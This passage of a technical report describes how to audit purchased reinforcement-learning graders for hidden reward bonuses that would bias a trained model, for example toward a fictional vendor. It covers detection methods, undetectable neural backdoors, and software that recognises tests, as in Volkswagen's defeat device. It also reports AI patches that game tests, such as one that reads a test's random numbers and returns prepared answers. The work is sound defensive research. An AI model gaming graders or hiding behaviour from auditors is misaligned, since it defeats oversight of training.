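These figures may understate how often reviewers would catch an implant. The patches contained ordinary mistakes, many of them failures to handle a case that the bug report had arguably never mentioned, and a bonus for one vendor would look much stranger. On the other hand, nobody had tried to hide the mistakes. When the reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect, which would save an auditor time. The 270 reviews by Opus cost $23.30, about nine cents each.

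Two studies tested something closer to sabotage. In one, cited by both Rajan and Shen et al., a language model identified malicious patches with 55.4% accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 50% if half the patches were malicious. In the other, *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for bug reports crafted to mislead an automatic repair program. They averaged 62.3% even when their instructions included extra information about security. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6 are older than the Claude 5.5 models, so current reviewers may well do better.

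Rajan also measured how well a model can predict what a test will do by reading it, which is close to the task of auditing a grader. One model wrote new tests to block known wrong patches, and a model acting as judge decided whether each test would succeed. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 (49%) were wrong. After tests that failed on the reference solution were discarded, 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts (38%) were wrong. Rajan advises running the code wherever that can settle the question. For a planted branch, that means running the grader on altered inputs.

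Some suppliers may deliver part of a grader as a compiled file, which is far harder to read than source code. BinaryAudit, a benchmark by the software company Quesma, tests how well AI agents find backdoors in such files. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed labels that would have made the compiled code easier to follow. The agents had free reverse-engineering tools, which turn machine code back into something like readable code. In most tasks, they had to report the backdoor and give the address of the function containing it.

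In February, Claude Opus 4.6 led by finding 49% of the backdoors, although a skilled human could have found them fairly easily. Models also reported nonexistent problems in clean files 28% of the time. On the benchmark's later leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49%, with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% with no false positives. The leaderboard includes none of the stronger models released in the autumn, so the best models now available would probably find more than 49%.

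In one of the failures, the researchers had added seven lines to a network program so that it would run any command arriving in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the function and the call that ran the command, but concluded that the call probably belonged to one of the program's normal features. It never checked where the command came from. Tracing it back, as in step 2 of the procedure, would have led to the incoming message.

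Program analysis could list every condition and input that can affect the reward, and a language model could then compare each item with the specification. The model would answer a short, specific question about each item instead of deciding where in a large program to look. Grabowski and colleagues found that agents were bad at deciding where to look, often opening functions at random or searching for obvious keywords. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on graders.

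A language model can also examine where the code came from. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess how 66 important packages in the Debian operating system are maintained, including whether contributors gained privileges irregularly and whether changes received enough review. An auditor could use the resulting risk ratings to decide which of a grader's libraries to read first.

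An attacker can also mislead reviewers by disguising malicious code. *Shape-Shifting Malicious Code in Software Backdoors via Language Models* (Ebrahimi Fard, Weissberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 28 people with computing experience tried to pick out which of three files concealed malicious code. They were right only 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Tracing depends less on how innocent a file looks. If a grader reads a documentation file while it calculates a score, that needs an explanation even if the file looks harmless.

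Buyers can't yet look up a detection rate for any of these methods on planted grader code. Android researchers had a similar problem, so they built *TriggerZoo* (2022), a collection of apps with automatically inserted logic bombs. A buyer could likewise plant harmless rules in a few of its own graders and count how many the auditors find.

### Where reading stops

No tool can find every implant in every possible program. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers questions about what a program does rather than how its code is written. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

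The Norvane case shows why. For any program, someone could write a grader that runs the program first and awards the bonus only if it finishes. A perfect detector could tell whether that bonus can ever take effect, and therefore whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

Samhi and colleagues note that detecting logic bombs is undecidable in this sense. An auditor may still be able to settle the question for a particular grader, and the short one above has so few conditions that a person can check them all. A buyer can also insist on graders that are easy to analyze and reject any that download code while running or build commands from text. Fratantonio and colleagues make a similar point about the US Defense Department's app store, where simply using such techniques would be suspicious.

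Difficult code can also keep the tool from finishing. Samhi and Bartel could not complete the analysis of a fifth of their apps within one hour each, and found that the time needed grew roughly exponentially with the number of objects in an app. A supplier could add useless objects to prevent the analysis from finishing. It makes sense to treat a grader that the tool cannot finish analyzing as suspicious for that reason alone.

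Tracing the reward back may also lead to data outside the code. Suppose the grader adds a "vendor adjustment" that it looks up in a table supplied with each task. The code is then the same for all 2,000 tasks and mentions neither Norvane nor Swiss francs. The auditor can still find the table by tracing back from the reward, but has to open it for every task, because a sample of 50 would probably include at most one of the 40 that matter.

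If the grader uses libraries, the auditor must also trace code that other people wrote and may later change. The buyer can fix the version of each library so that training uses the same code that the auditor read. If the supplier's server calculates the score, the auditor can't read the code that does so. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that an app which waits for a signal from a server must still contain a check for that signal. A grader that only passes on a score from a server needs no such check, so the buyer would have to insist on running the scoring code on its own machines.

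When a language model does the grading, the trace leads to the model's instructions and weights. An auditor can compare the instructions, including the rubric, with the specification line by line. But nobody can reliably find a preference for Norvane by reading the weights, and this limitation matters most when the supplier has trained the grading model.

Even in the short example, the trace doesn't end at `order`, because the simulated shop produced that order and may be biased toward Norvane. An auditor can read the simulator's code too, but it may be many times longer than the grader. The simulator's specification, if there is one, is also unlikely to state how often a vendor's page should fail to load.

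## Can running the grader on altered inputs expose a trigger?

An auditor can learn a lot about a grader without reading it, by feeding it attempts and comparing the scores. This works even if the code is too complex to trace or the grader is a neural network with no readable rules. The hard part is choosing the inputs, because a planted bonus shows up only when an input meets its condition.

### Changing what should not matter

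In the simplest test, the auditor takes an attempt, changes a feature that the specification treats as irrelevant, and checks that the score stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require the auditor to know the right score. In the Norvane tasks, the vendor's name, the currency and the date shouldn't affect the score if the items, the total and the budget stay the same.

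Suppose the auditor takes a valid order and varies two features, using Alder, another fictitious firm, as the alternative vendor:

| Currency | Vendor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US dollars | Alder | 1.00 |
| US dollars | Norvane | 1.00 |
| Swiss francs | Alder | 1.00 |
| Swiss francs | Norvane | 1.05 |

An auditor who started from the first row and changed one feature at a time would see 1.00 every time, so the test has to cover combinations of features. With 12 currencies and 30 vendors, there are 360 combinations per task, or 720,000 for the whole package. If this small grader scores 1,000 orders a second, testing them all takes 12 minutes.

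The auditor can use fewer runs by keeping each task's own currency and swapping only the vendor, because the bonus can affect training only if some of the purchased tasks meet its condition. This takes 60,000 runs, or one minute. The test has to include every task, because a small sample could miss all 40 that use Swiss francs. The auditor must also change the vendor's name everywhere it appears, including the task file and the simulated shop, or the grader may reject a valid order as inconsistent.

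A trigger may also depend on the date, so the auditor can run the grader with the machine's clock set to various dates, especially those on which the buyer plans to train.

Legitimate rules will cause some false alarms. If the currency of a 412.50 order is changed to yen, the order fails the whole-number check and the score drops to 0. An auditor can explain that in a minute, but a grader with hundreds of such exceptions would produce a long list of false alarms to explain.

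When a language model does the grading, its scores may vary from run to run, which can hide a bonus of 0.05. If repeated scores of the same input have a standard deviation of 0.1, the auditor needs about 72 runs each of the original and altered inputs before a difference of 0.05 equals three standard errors. Pooling results over many tasks reduces the runs needed per task, provided that the bonus applies to most of them.

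### Lines that never run

The second test records which lines of the grader run on ordinary attempts, and a person reads the rest. Suppose the auditor scores one correct order for each of the 2,000 tasks, none of the Swiss franc orders is from Norvane, and no task uses yen. The line that adds 0.05, the line that returns 0 when there is no order, and the whole-number check for yen never run, so the auditor reads those three lines.

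A yes-or-no record of whether each line ran works less well on attempts from real training. Eight attempts at each of the 40 tasks make 320 rollouts. If the model picks Norvane in a quarter of them, the bonus line runs 80 times and is marked as covered. Counting the runs solves this, since 80 out of 16,000 still stands out as rare.

In larger programs the list of unused lines can be long. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, found that their automated tests reached an average of about 32% of the changed code in 337 updates to open-source programs. They point out that code made deliberately hard to reach may draw attention, because developers look at coverage reports to improve their tests. A bonus that comes from a table leaves no such clue, because the line that looks it up runs on every order and adds zero to nearly all of them.

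### Comparing a new version with the last trusted one

When a supplier updates a grader, the auditor can run a third test by comparing the old and new versions. Suppose the supplier says version 2 of the purchasing grader now handles yen correctly. The auditor runs 16,000 saved rollouts through both versions, and only scores for yen orders should change. If 80 Norvane orders in Swiss francs also go from 1.00 to 1.05, the supplier should explain why. The comparison can't reveal a rule that was already in version 1.

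Kokkonis and colleagues automated this kind of comparison for ordinary software in a tool called Lily. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Lily records which types of system call the new version makes as it runs. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

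Lily raises an alarm only if an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that meets two conditions. The new version must never produce that combination on a set of standard test inputs, which Lily has built up from earlier fuzzing, and the old version must not produce it on the same input. The first condition filters out new features that show up in normal use, and the second filters out odd behavior that was already in the old version.

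The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, using 13 backdoored and 432 safe commits (single recorded changes to the code), and 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases (packaged versions that combine many changes). They tested each version in 20 ten-minute runs.

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| False alarms, both conditions | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
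| False alarms, only "the old version doesn't do this" | 902 of 8,640 (10%) | 581 of 1,000 (58%) |
| False alarms, only "unusual for the new version" | 1,168 of 8,640 (14%) | 199 of 1,000 (20%) |

Lily caught all 63 backdoored versions at least once. It also narrowed the search, from 1,407 changed lines to seven in one release of the file server vsFTPd where attackers really had planted a backdoor. A single program, a sound library, produced 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Most of the missed releases came from three programs whose older versions had immature fuzzing set-ups.

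These are good results, but the 63 versions contain only 13 different backdoors, ten of them synthetic. An attacker can also corrupt the standard inputs. When 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor were added to that set, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms on about 18% of the runs on safe releases.

A buyer examining a first delivery has no older version to compare it with. Lily's predecessor, ROSA (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), needs only one version. It fuzzes the program briefly to collect typical inputs, then fuzzes it for longer and compares each new input with the typical one that took the most similar path through the code. If the two inputs trigger different system calls, ROSA reports a possible backdoor. It found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, succeeding in 87% of runs and taking an hour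 and a half on average. A person then had to check about seven reports per program.

### What would have to change for graders

Neither tool would detect the Norvane bonus. The vsFTPd backdoor opened a remote shell, which requires system calls that a file server doesn't normally make in that combination, while adding 0.05 to a number requires no system calls. A version for graders would have to monitor the score, but scores are supposed to differ between attempts. Two nearly identical orders can follow almost the same path through the code and score 1 and 0 because one is a dollar over budget.

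The vendor-swapping test could solve this. A version of Lily for graders might raise an alarm only if an order's score changed between grader versions and swapping the vendor also changed the score in the new version. The yen fix would meet only the first condition, while a Norvane order in Swiss francs would meet both. Lily's false alarm rates suggest that requiring both conditions would matter, since flagging everything new would have stopped more than half of the safe release runs.

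A fuzzer changes its inputs more or less blindly, and most random changes to an order would produce something no agent could submit. The tool would also have to generate valid orders, or working code patches in a coding environment. Fuzzing needs far more runs than a slow grader allows. If a coding task's tests take a minute, a ten-minute session on one processor gives only ten runs.

### Why random inputs miss rare triggers

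If a random input meets the trigger's condition with probability p, the chance that n inputs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each input has a small chance p of hitting the trigger, an auditor needs about 3/p inputs for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Suppose the auditor has no list of vendors and tries random seven-letter names on orders in Swiss francs. Ignoring capitals, there are 26⁷ such names, about 8 billion, so reaching 95% takes about 24 billion tries, or roughly nine months at 1,000 a second.

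Modern fuzzers can get around this by splitting a comparison with a fixed word into separate comparisons for each character. The fuzzer then gets feedback when the first letter is right and can move on to the second, so finding "norvane" takes at most 7 × 26 = 182 guesses.

Splitting doesn't help when a trigger requires a valid cryptographic signature. In 2024, attackers hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, that responded only to messages signed with their private key. ROSA's benchmark excludes this backdoor because no fuzzer could produce a valid signature in a reasonable time.

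A planted reward rule must take effect repeatedly during training, or the model learns nothing from it. The buyer's training logs will therefore contain inputs that trigger it, even if no one could have guessed them. An ordinary backdoor, like the one in XZ, doesn't have this weakness because it can go unused for years until the attacker sends the secret input.

### Graders that are neural networks

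Some purchased graders are trained models, and there are mathematical limits on testing these. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In both, an attacker with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer.

Their first result applies to any classifier. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. Without the attacker's signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing with altered inputs can't find the backdoor. Someone who examines the model's weights may still notice the added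 check.

The second result covers auditors who can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, and no efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. But the proof covers only two kinds of simple network, both with a single hidden layer. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard to solve, and for the other, that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

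Later researchers have removed some of these restrictions. In May, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extended guarantees of this kind to standard image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors in deep networks that no one could reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights and limits how sharply the later layers can respond to changes. They also point out that one of the 2022 constructions is flawed because an outsider without the key could fool the model at least as well as someone with it. They describe a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that remains far from practical.

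How the supplier installs the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if it enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender can learn any trigger rule that the model can learn, given as many labeled examples. This is little help to a buyer whose supplier controls the whole training process and can set the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks at the start.

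So a neural grader that passes every altered-input test might still contain an implant. But the implant has to act during training, which again constrains the supplier. The model in training can't produce a valid signature, so the supplier would have to put one in the task files, where the training logs would capture it.

A buyer may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of its examples is a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the results. Each request looks random, so a wrong answer is no more likely for values of x and y that would normally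 trigger an error than for any others. After enough repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

The method works because the structure of addition lets the user break one question into random ones. The guarantees in the 2024 paper apply when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or another restricted type of function. Nobody has shown that the quality of a purchase order or a code patch has any such structure.

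A buyer can still use the idea without the proof. Before the grader receives an order, the buyer's software could replace every vendor's name with a random label and every date with a standard one. The grader could then no longer favor Norvane by name. This works only for features that are irrelevant to the task, and a grader might still recognize Norvane by its prices or product descriptions.

### Software that recognizes a test

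All of these tests assume that the grader gives the same scores in the audit as it does in training. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of software that behaved differently during tests. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers and its speed following a published schedule, so the people who programmed the engine knew what a test looked like.

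For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had been below it in the laboratory. The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, which suggests that diesels could comply. The report didn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

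Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out how the software recognized a test (*How They Did It*, 2017). When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within set ranges. It then compared the distance the car had traveled over time with up to seven profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the distance fell outside every profile, the software could switch to settings that polluted more. The check had the misleading name "acoustic condition".

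The software stayed in its clean mode until something ruled out a test. Occasionally treating ordinary driving as a test was acceptable, but treating a test as ordinary driving could have exposed the cheating. A Fiat model used a simpler method, cutting back one of its pollution controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. An auditor who runs a grader for only a few minutes could miss a similar time-based rule.

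Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the engine software and found potential defeat devices, as regulators call them, in 406, covering eight years. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code for both carmakers, which then enabled it. Volkswagen admitted using the device, so regulators were deceived, not the supplier's customer. Still, the case shows that a supplier's code can pass official tests for years while behaving differently in use.

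A grader could have more ways to detect that it is being tested than an engine computer has. The date, the machine's name, an internet connection or the number of attempts scored so far might each distinguish an audit from a training run. The tool that records which lines of code run might also reveal the audit, which is a reason to repeat some tests without it.

### Replaying the training inputs offline

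The remedy is for the buyer to make the audit and the training run look the same to the grader by running both in identical containers, with the same library versions, no internet access and the same clock setting. Without a connection, the supplier can't signal to the grader that the audit is over, and a grader that needs the supplier's server won't run.

Developers already have other reasons to isolate purchased graders. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger isolation for untrusted code and for software that a model's outputs could compromise, along with tighter limits on internet access. Purchased graders fit that description well. OpenAI was concerned about cyberattacks by its own models, but the same barriers would help with an audit.

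During training, the buyer logs everything the grader receives and every score it returns. The auditor then runs the grader again on the logged inputs, at first unchanged. If an order earned 1.05 in training and earns 1.00 in the replay, the score depends on something outside the logged input, such as a hidden counter or the date. If the grader is a language model, its scores may vary anyway, so the auditor would compare averages over many orders.

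If the replayed score is still 1.05, the auditor changes the vendor's name and runs the order again. This repeats the earlier altered-input test on inputs known to have occurred in training. In the Norvane case, all 80 affected orders would lose their bonus when the name changed.

Replaying the logs after the main training run is too late to protect the trained model. The buyer could first do a short pilot run with a smaller model and replay those logs, but if that model never chooses Norvane, it won't trigger the bonus. Swapping other vendors' names into the logs before replaying them covers that case.

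The auditor still has to guess which features to change. If the bonus depended on a polite phrase in the agent's message to the vendor, changing the vendor, the currency and the date would leave every replayed score identical to the one in the log.

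## What does an independent grader reveal?

An auditor can avoid guessing the trigger by working out what each score should have been. The buyer builds an independent grader for the same tasks, using none of the supplier's code, tests or reference solutions. The auditor scores the same saved rollouts with both graders and studies those where the scores differ. If the supplier's purchasing grader added 0.05 for a polite phrase in the agent's message, the independent grader would give those orders 1.00 instead of 1.05, even if nobody had thought to test for politeness.

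For the Norvane tasks, the second grader needs only a few lines of code to check the items and the total. It would give the 16,000 saved rollouts the same scores as the supplier's grader, except on the 80 Norvane orders in Swiss francs and any yen orders with fractional totals. Most tasks are harder to score than these, and two graders will often give different scores even when neither contains planted reward logic.

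The auditor should look at differences in both directions. Instead of adding 0.05 to Norvane's orders, a supplier could leave them at 1.00 and take 0.05 off valid orders from everyone else. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the model would learn exactly the same preference from a group in which every order is valid.

The comparison covers only the scoring, so it would miss a biased simulator or a biased choice of tasks.

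### What independence requires

A second grader can lose its independence without the buyer noticing if it relies on the supplier's reference solutions. For example, if the grader is a language model that compares each order with the reference solution, and the reference orders in the 40 Swiss franc tasks all come from Norvane, the model may mark other vendors down, as the implant does. Similarly, in coding tasks, a supplier whose tests require an insecure setting can put that setting in the reference solution, and new tests based on that solution will require it too.

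For tasks taken from open-source projects, the auditor can fetch the original fix from the project's public history. For other tasks, the buyer has to commission its own reference solutions. A reference solution can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In a public set of coding tasks, Rajan found 15 cases in which a model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution did.

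Both graders also implement the same specification, so a sentence planted in it about preferring "established vendors" will affect both. The buyer should write the specification, or at least approve every requirement in it. The second grader should read the order itself rather than a "requirements met" flag calculated by the supplier's simulator. If the second grader is a language model, it should not be one the buyer has already trained on this supplier's environments, because that model may have learned to favor Norvane.

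### Mistakes that separate graders share

Two graders that share only a specification can still make the same mistakes. Engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another will fail on it.

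*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

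Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if failures were independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and all the shared faults the researchers had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

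Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed the initial tests failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected. Many computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

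A buyer who has a language model write the second grader should use a different model from the supplier's, if the buyer can find out which one that was. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Changing the model reduced shared failures somewhat, but changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows.

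When language models do the grading themselves, adding more of them provides less evidence than their number suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Judges built on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies barely helped. Mixing strong models with small open ones gave more independent evidence, though on one of the two test sets it was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges alone.

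Training can exploit a mistake that several reward models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, starting from five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. They grouped the reward models into ensembles of five and trained other models against each ensemble's combined score. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from different starting models, but did not end it. In the reward models' training data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers contained lists. Every member of the ensemble had overvalued lists, so disagreement among them gave no warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that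 disagreement among judges carries no information about an error they all share.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for an auditor looking for bugs than for one looking for an implant. Two programmers may both forget to handle yen, but they are very unlikely to both invent a bonus for Norvane. If two graders make the same honest mistakes, they disagree less often, which makes a planted rule easier to see. The exception is a planted preference that language models already tend to have, such as for long answers or lists. A second language model might have the same preference, so the auditor would need people, or a program that checks facts, to catch the implant.

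### Wrong answers that honest tests reward

Auditors also need to know how often ordinary graders are wrong, because they have to find an implant among those errors. Rajan's study, revised in November 2026, provides some of the best figures for coding tasks. All the faults in the study were accidental, so it doesn't measure how well its method would detect an implant.

The first part covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. An attacker language model tried to write patches that passed each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran every patch and compared the passing ones to the reference solution, first by their text and then by running both on 6 to 12 further inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger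 model, this share averaged 57.8% over three runs.

These figures depend on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be a valid fix. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. The attackers had also seen part of the reference solution. When Rajan withheld it from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, and 31% of the patches that passed were the correct fix. A model in training normally wouldn't see the reference solution, so 32.0% is probably the more relevant figure for a buyer.

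The second part is closer to the buyer's problem because it examines rollouts that developers had used to train a model. The rollouts come from a public set of 5,016 that the developers had kept because their patches passed the tests. Rajan took one rollout per task from 12 code repositories, excluding patches that matched the reference solution, and obtained a clear result for 873. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 rollouts that differed from the reference solution on an input in the bug report. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reviewed them, without seeing the first verdicts.

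| Result | Rollouts | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference solution on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to at least one reviewer | 92 | 10.5% |
| Wrong fix, according to Opus 5.5 | 60 | 6.9% |
| Wrong fix, according to both reviewers | 56 | 6.4% |

Rajan's main figure is 6.9%. One of the wrong patches detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service. A supplier might plant a test that rewards such a removal, but this patch passed because the tests didn't check for it.

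The rate was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a third, for which Rajan used a stricter review. No person checked any of these verdicts, but running the code had already shown that each patch behaved differently from the reference solution.

Rajan prefers running the code to asking a model, largely because of an attempt to have a model repair the tests. Of the new tests that either passed or failed on the reference solution, 62% failed, so they would have rejected a correct answer. After Rajan discarded those, the model judge was still wrong on 38% of the verdicts that execution could check, each time because the test accepted both the right patch and the wrong one. In the run without that filter, the judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

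Execution also corrected Rajan's own results. The first version of the study, in June, reported that 14 of the 49 tasks accepted wrong patches, but three of the 14 had accepted only the correct fix.

The weak point for a buyer is the reference solution. Running two patches shows only whether they behave differently, so someone still has to know which one is right. Rajan's reference solutions came from the projects' own histories or from reversing a bug that researchers had inserted. A buyer can't trust a supplier's reference solution in the same way.

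### How ordinary disagreement hides an implant

Suppose the buyer of the 2,000 purchasing tasks uses a more realistic specification that leaves some questions open, such as whether delivery charges count toward the budget. The two graders resolve these questions differently, so they disagree about at least one rollout in 7% of the tasks, or about 140. The planted bonus also causes a disagreement in each of the 40 Swiss franc tasks, because the model picks Norvane at least once in each. This brings the number of tasks with a disagreement to almost 180.

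Nobody knows the honest rate precisely enough to call the rise suspicious. If the rate were exactly 7%, the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11, so 180 would be more than three standard deviations too high. But a rate of 9% would produce 180 disagreements with no implant. Rajan's two reviewers gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5% for the same rollouts, which would mean 128 to 210 disagreements in 2,000 tasks. The true range for a purchased grader is probably wider, since honest graders can also disagree when the supplier's tests reject a correct answer.

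Grouping the tasks by invoice currency makes the implant obvious:

| Invoice currency | Tasks | Tasks with a disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 1,100 | 77 | 7% |
| Euros | 560 | 39 | 7% |
| Other currencies | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Swiss francs | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| All tasks | 2,000 | 177 | 9% |

At a rate of 7%, the auditor would expect about three disagreements among the 40 Swiss franc tasks. The chance of disagreements on all 40 is around 1 in 10⁴⁶. The auditor can estimate the honest rate from the tasks in other currencies, so there is no need to know it in advance.

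The direction of the disagreements is a second clue. Two graders without planted logic usually differ in both directions, with one stricter about delivery charges and the other about substitutes for missing items. In the Swiss franc tasks, nearly all the differences would favor the same vendor.

### Choosing what to group by

The grouping works only if the auditor picks the right feature, so the auditor still has to partly guess the trigger. That is easier than before because the auditor can look through a list of real disagreements and sort them by hundreds of features in seconds without rerunning the grader.

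A trigger is likely to be a feature of the task, such as its currency, language, date, prompt template or delivery batch, or the contractor who wrote it. Features of the rollout describe the behavior that an implant might reward, such as which vendor the agent chose, which software library it installed, which outside address it sent data to, or how long its answer was.

For the second group, it helps to ask who would benefit if the model behaved this way everywhere. The auditor could list the supplier, its owners and investors, its other customers and their competitors, and check whether disagreements favor any of them. In the Norvane case, the auditor would sort the disagreements by vendor and check which firms gain when the supplier's score is higher. The question is less useful if the beneficiary isn't named in the rollout. For example, insecure code benefits whoever later attacks it,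 so the auditor would have to sort by security flaw instead.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. An auditor who records 50 features with 20 possible values each has 1,000 groups to test. If a group counts as suspicious whenever chance would produce its result less than 5% of the time, up to 50 groups will look suspicious in a purchase with no implant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups tested, so a group counts as suspicious only if chance would produce its result less than 0.005% of the time.

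The correction costs surprisingly little when an implant affects most of a group:

| Groups tested | Disagreements needed among 40 tasks (about 3 expected) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 490,000 (every pair of values from two different features) | 15 |

The auditor can therefore test pairs of conditions, which matters if a trigger requires two at once, such as Swiss francs and a delivery date in March. Implants that affect only a few tasks are harder to detect. With 1,000 groups, a group of three tasks would not pass the corrected test even if the graders disagreed on all three, though a group of four with four disagreements would. An implant that small might not affect a large model anyway, since most published attacks on language models needed a hundred or more poisoned examples.

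The auditor should count tasks in these tests, not rollouts, because eight attempts at the same task are likely to raise the same question about delivery charges. Hossain and colleagues show how misleading it can be to count related results separately. They compared two sets of answers using ten judges' votes on each of 100 items. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of their samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each item once.

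A language model could read the disagreements and suggest features that nobody had listed, such as the polite phrase. Some suggestions will fit only by coincidence, so the auditor should show the model half of the tasks and test its suggestions on the other half. Each half would contain about 20 of the 40 Swiss franc tasks, which is enough.

If a group stands out, its rollouts are worth reading, though the explanation may be innocent, as with the whole-number check for yen.

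### Why small score differences matter

Checking only whether both graders passed the rollout would hide the Norvane bonus, because 1.00 and 1.05 are both passes. Ignoring differences below 0.1 as rounding or noise would also hide it.

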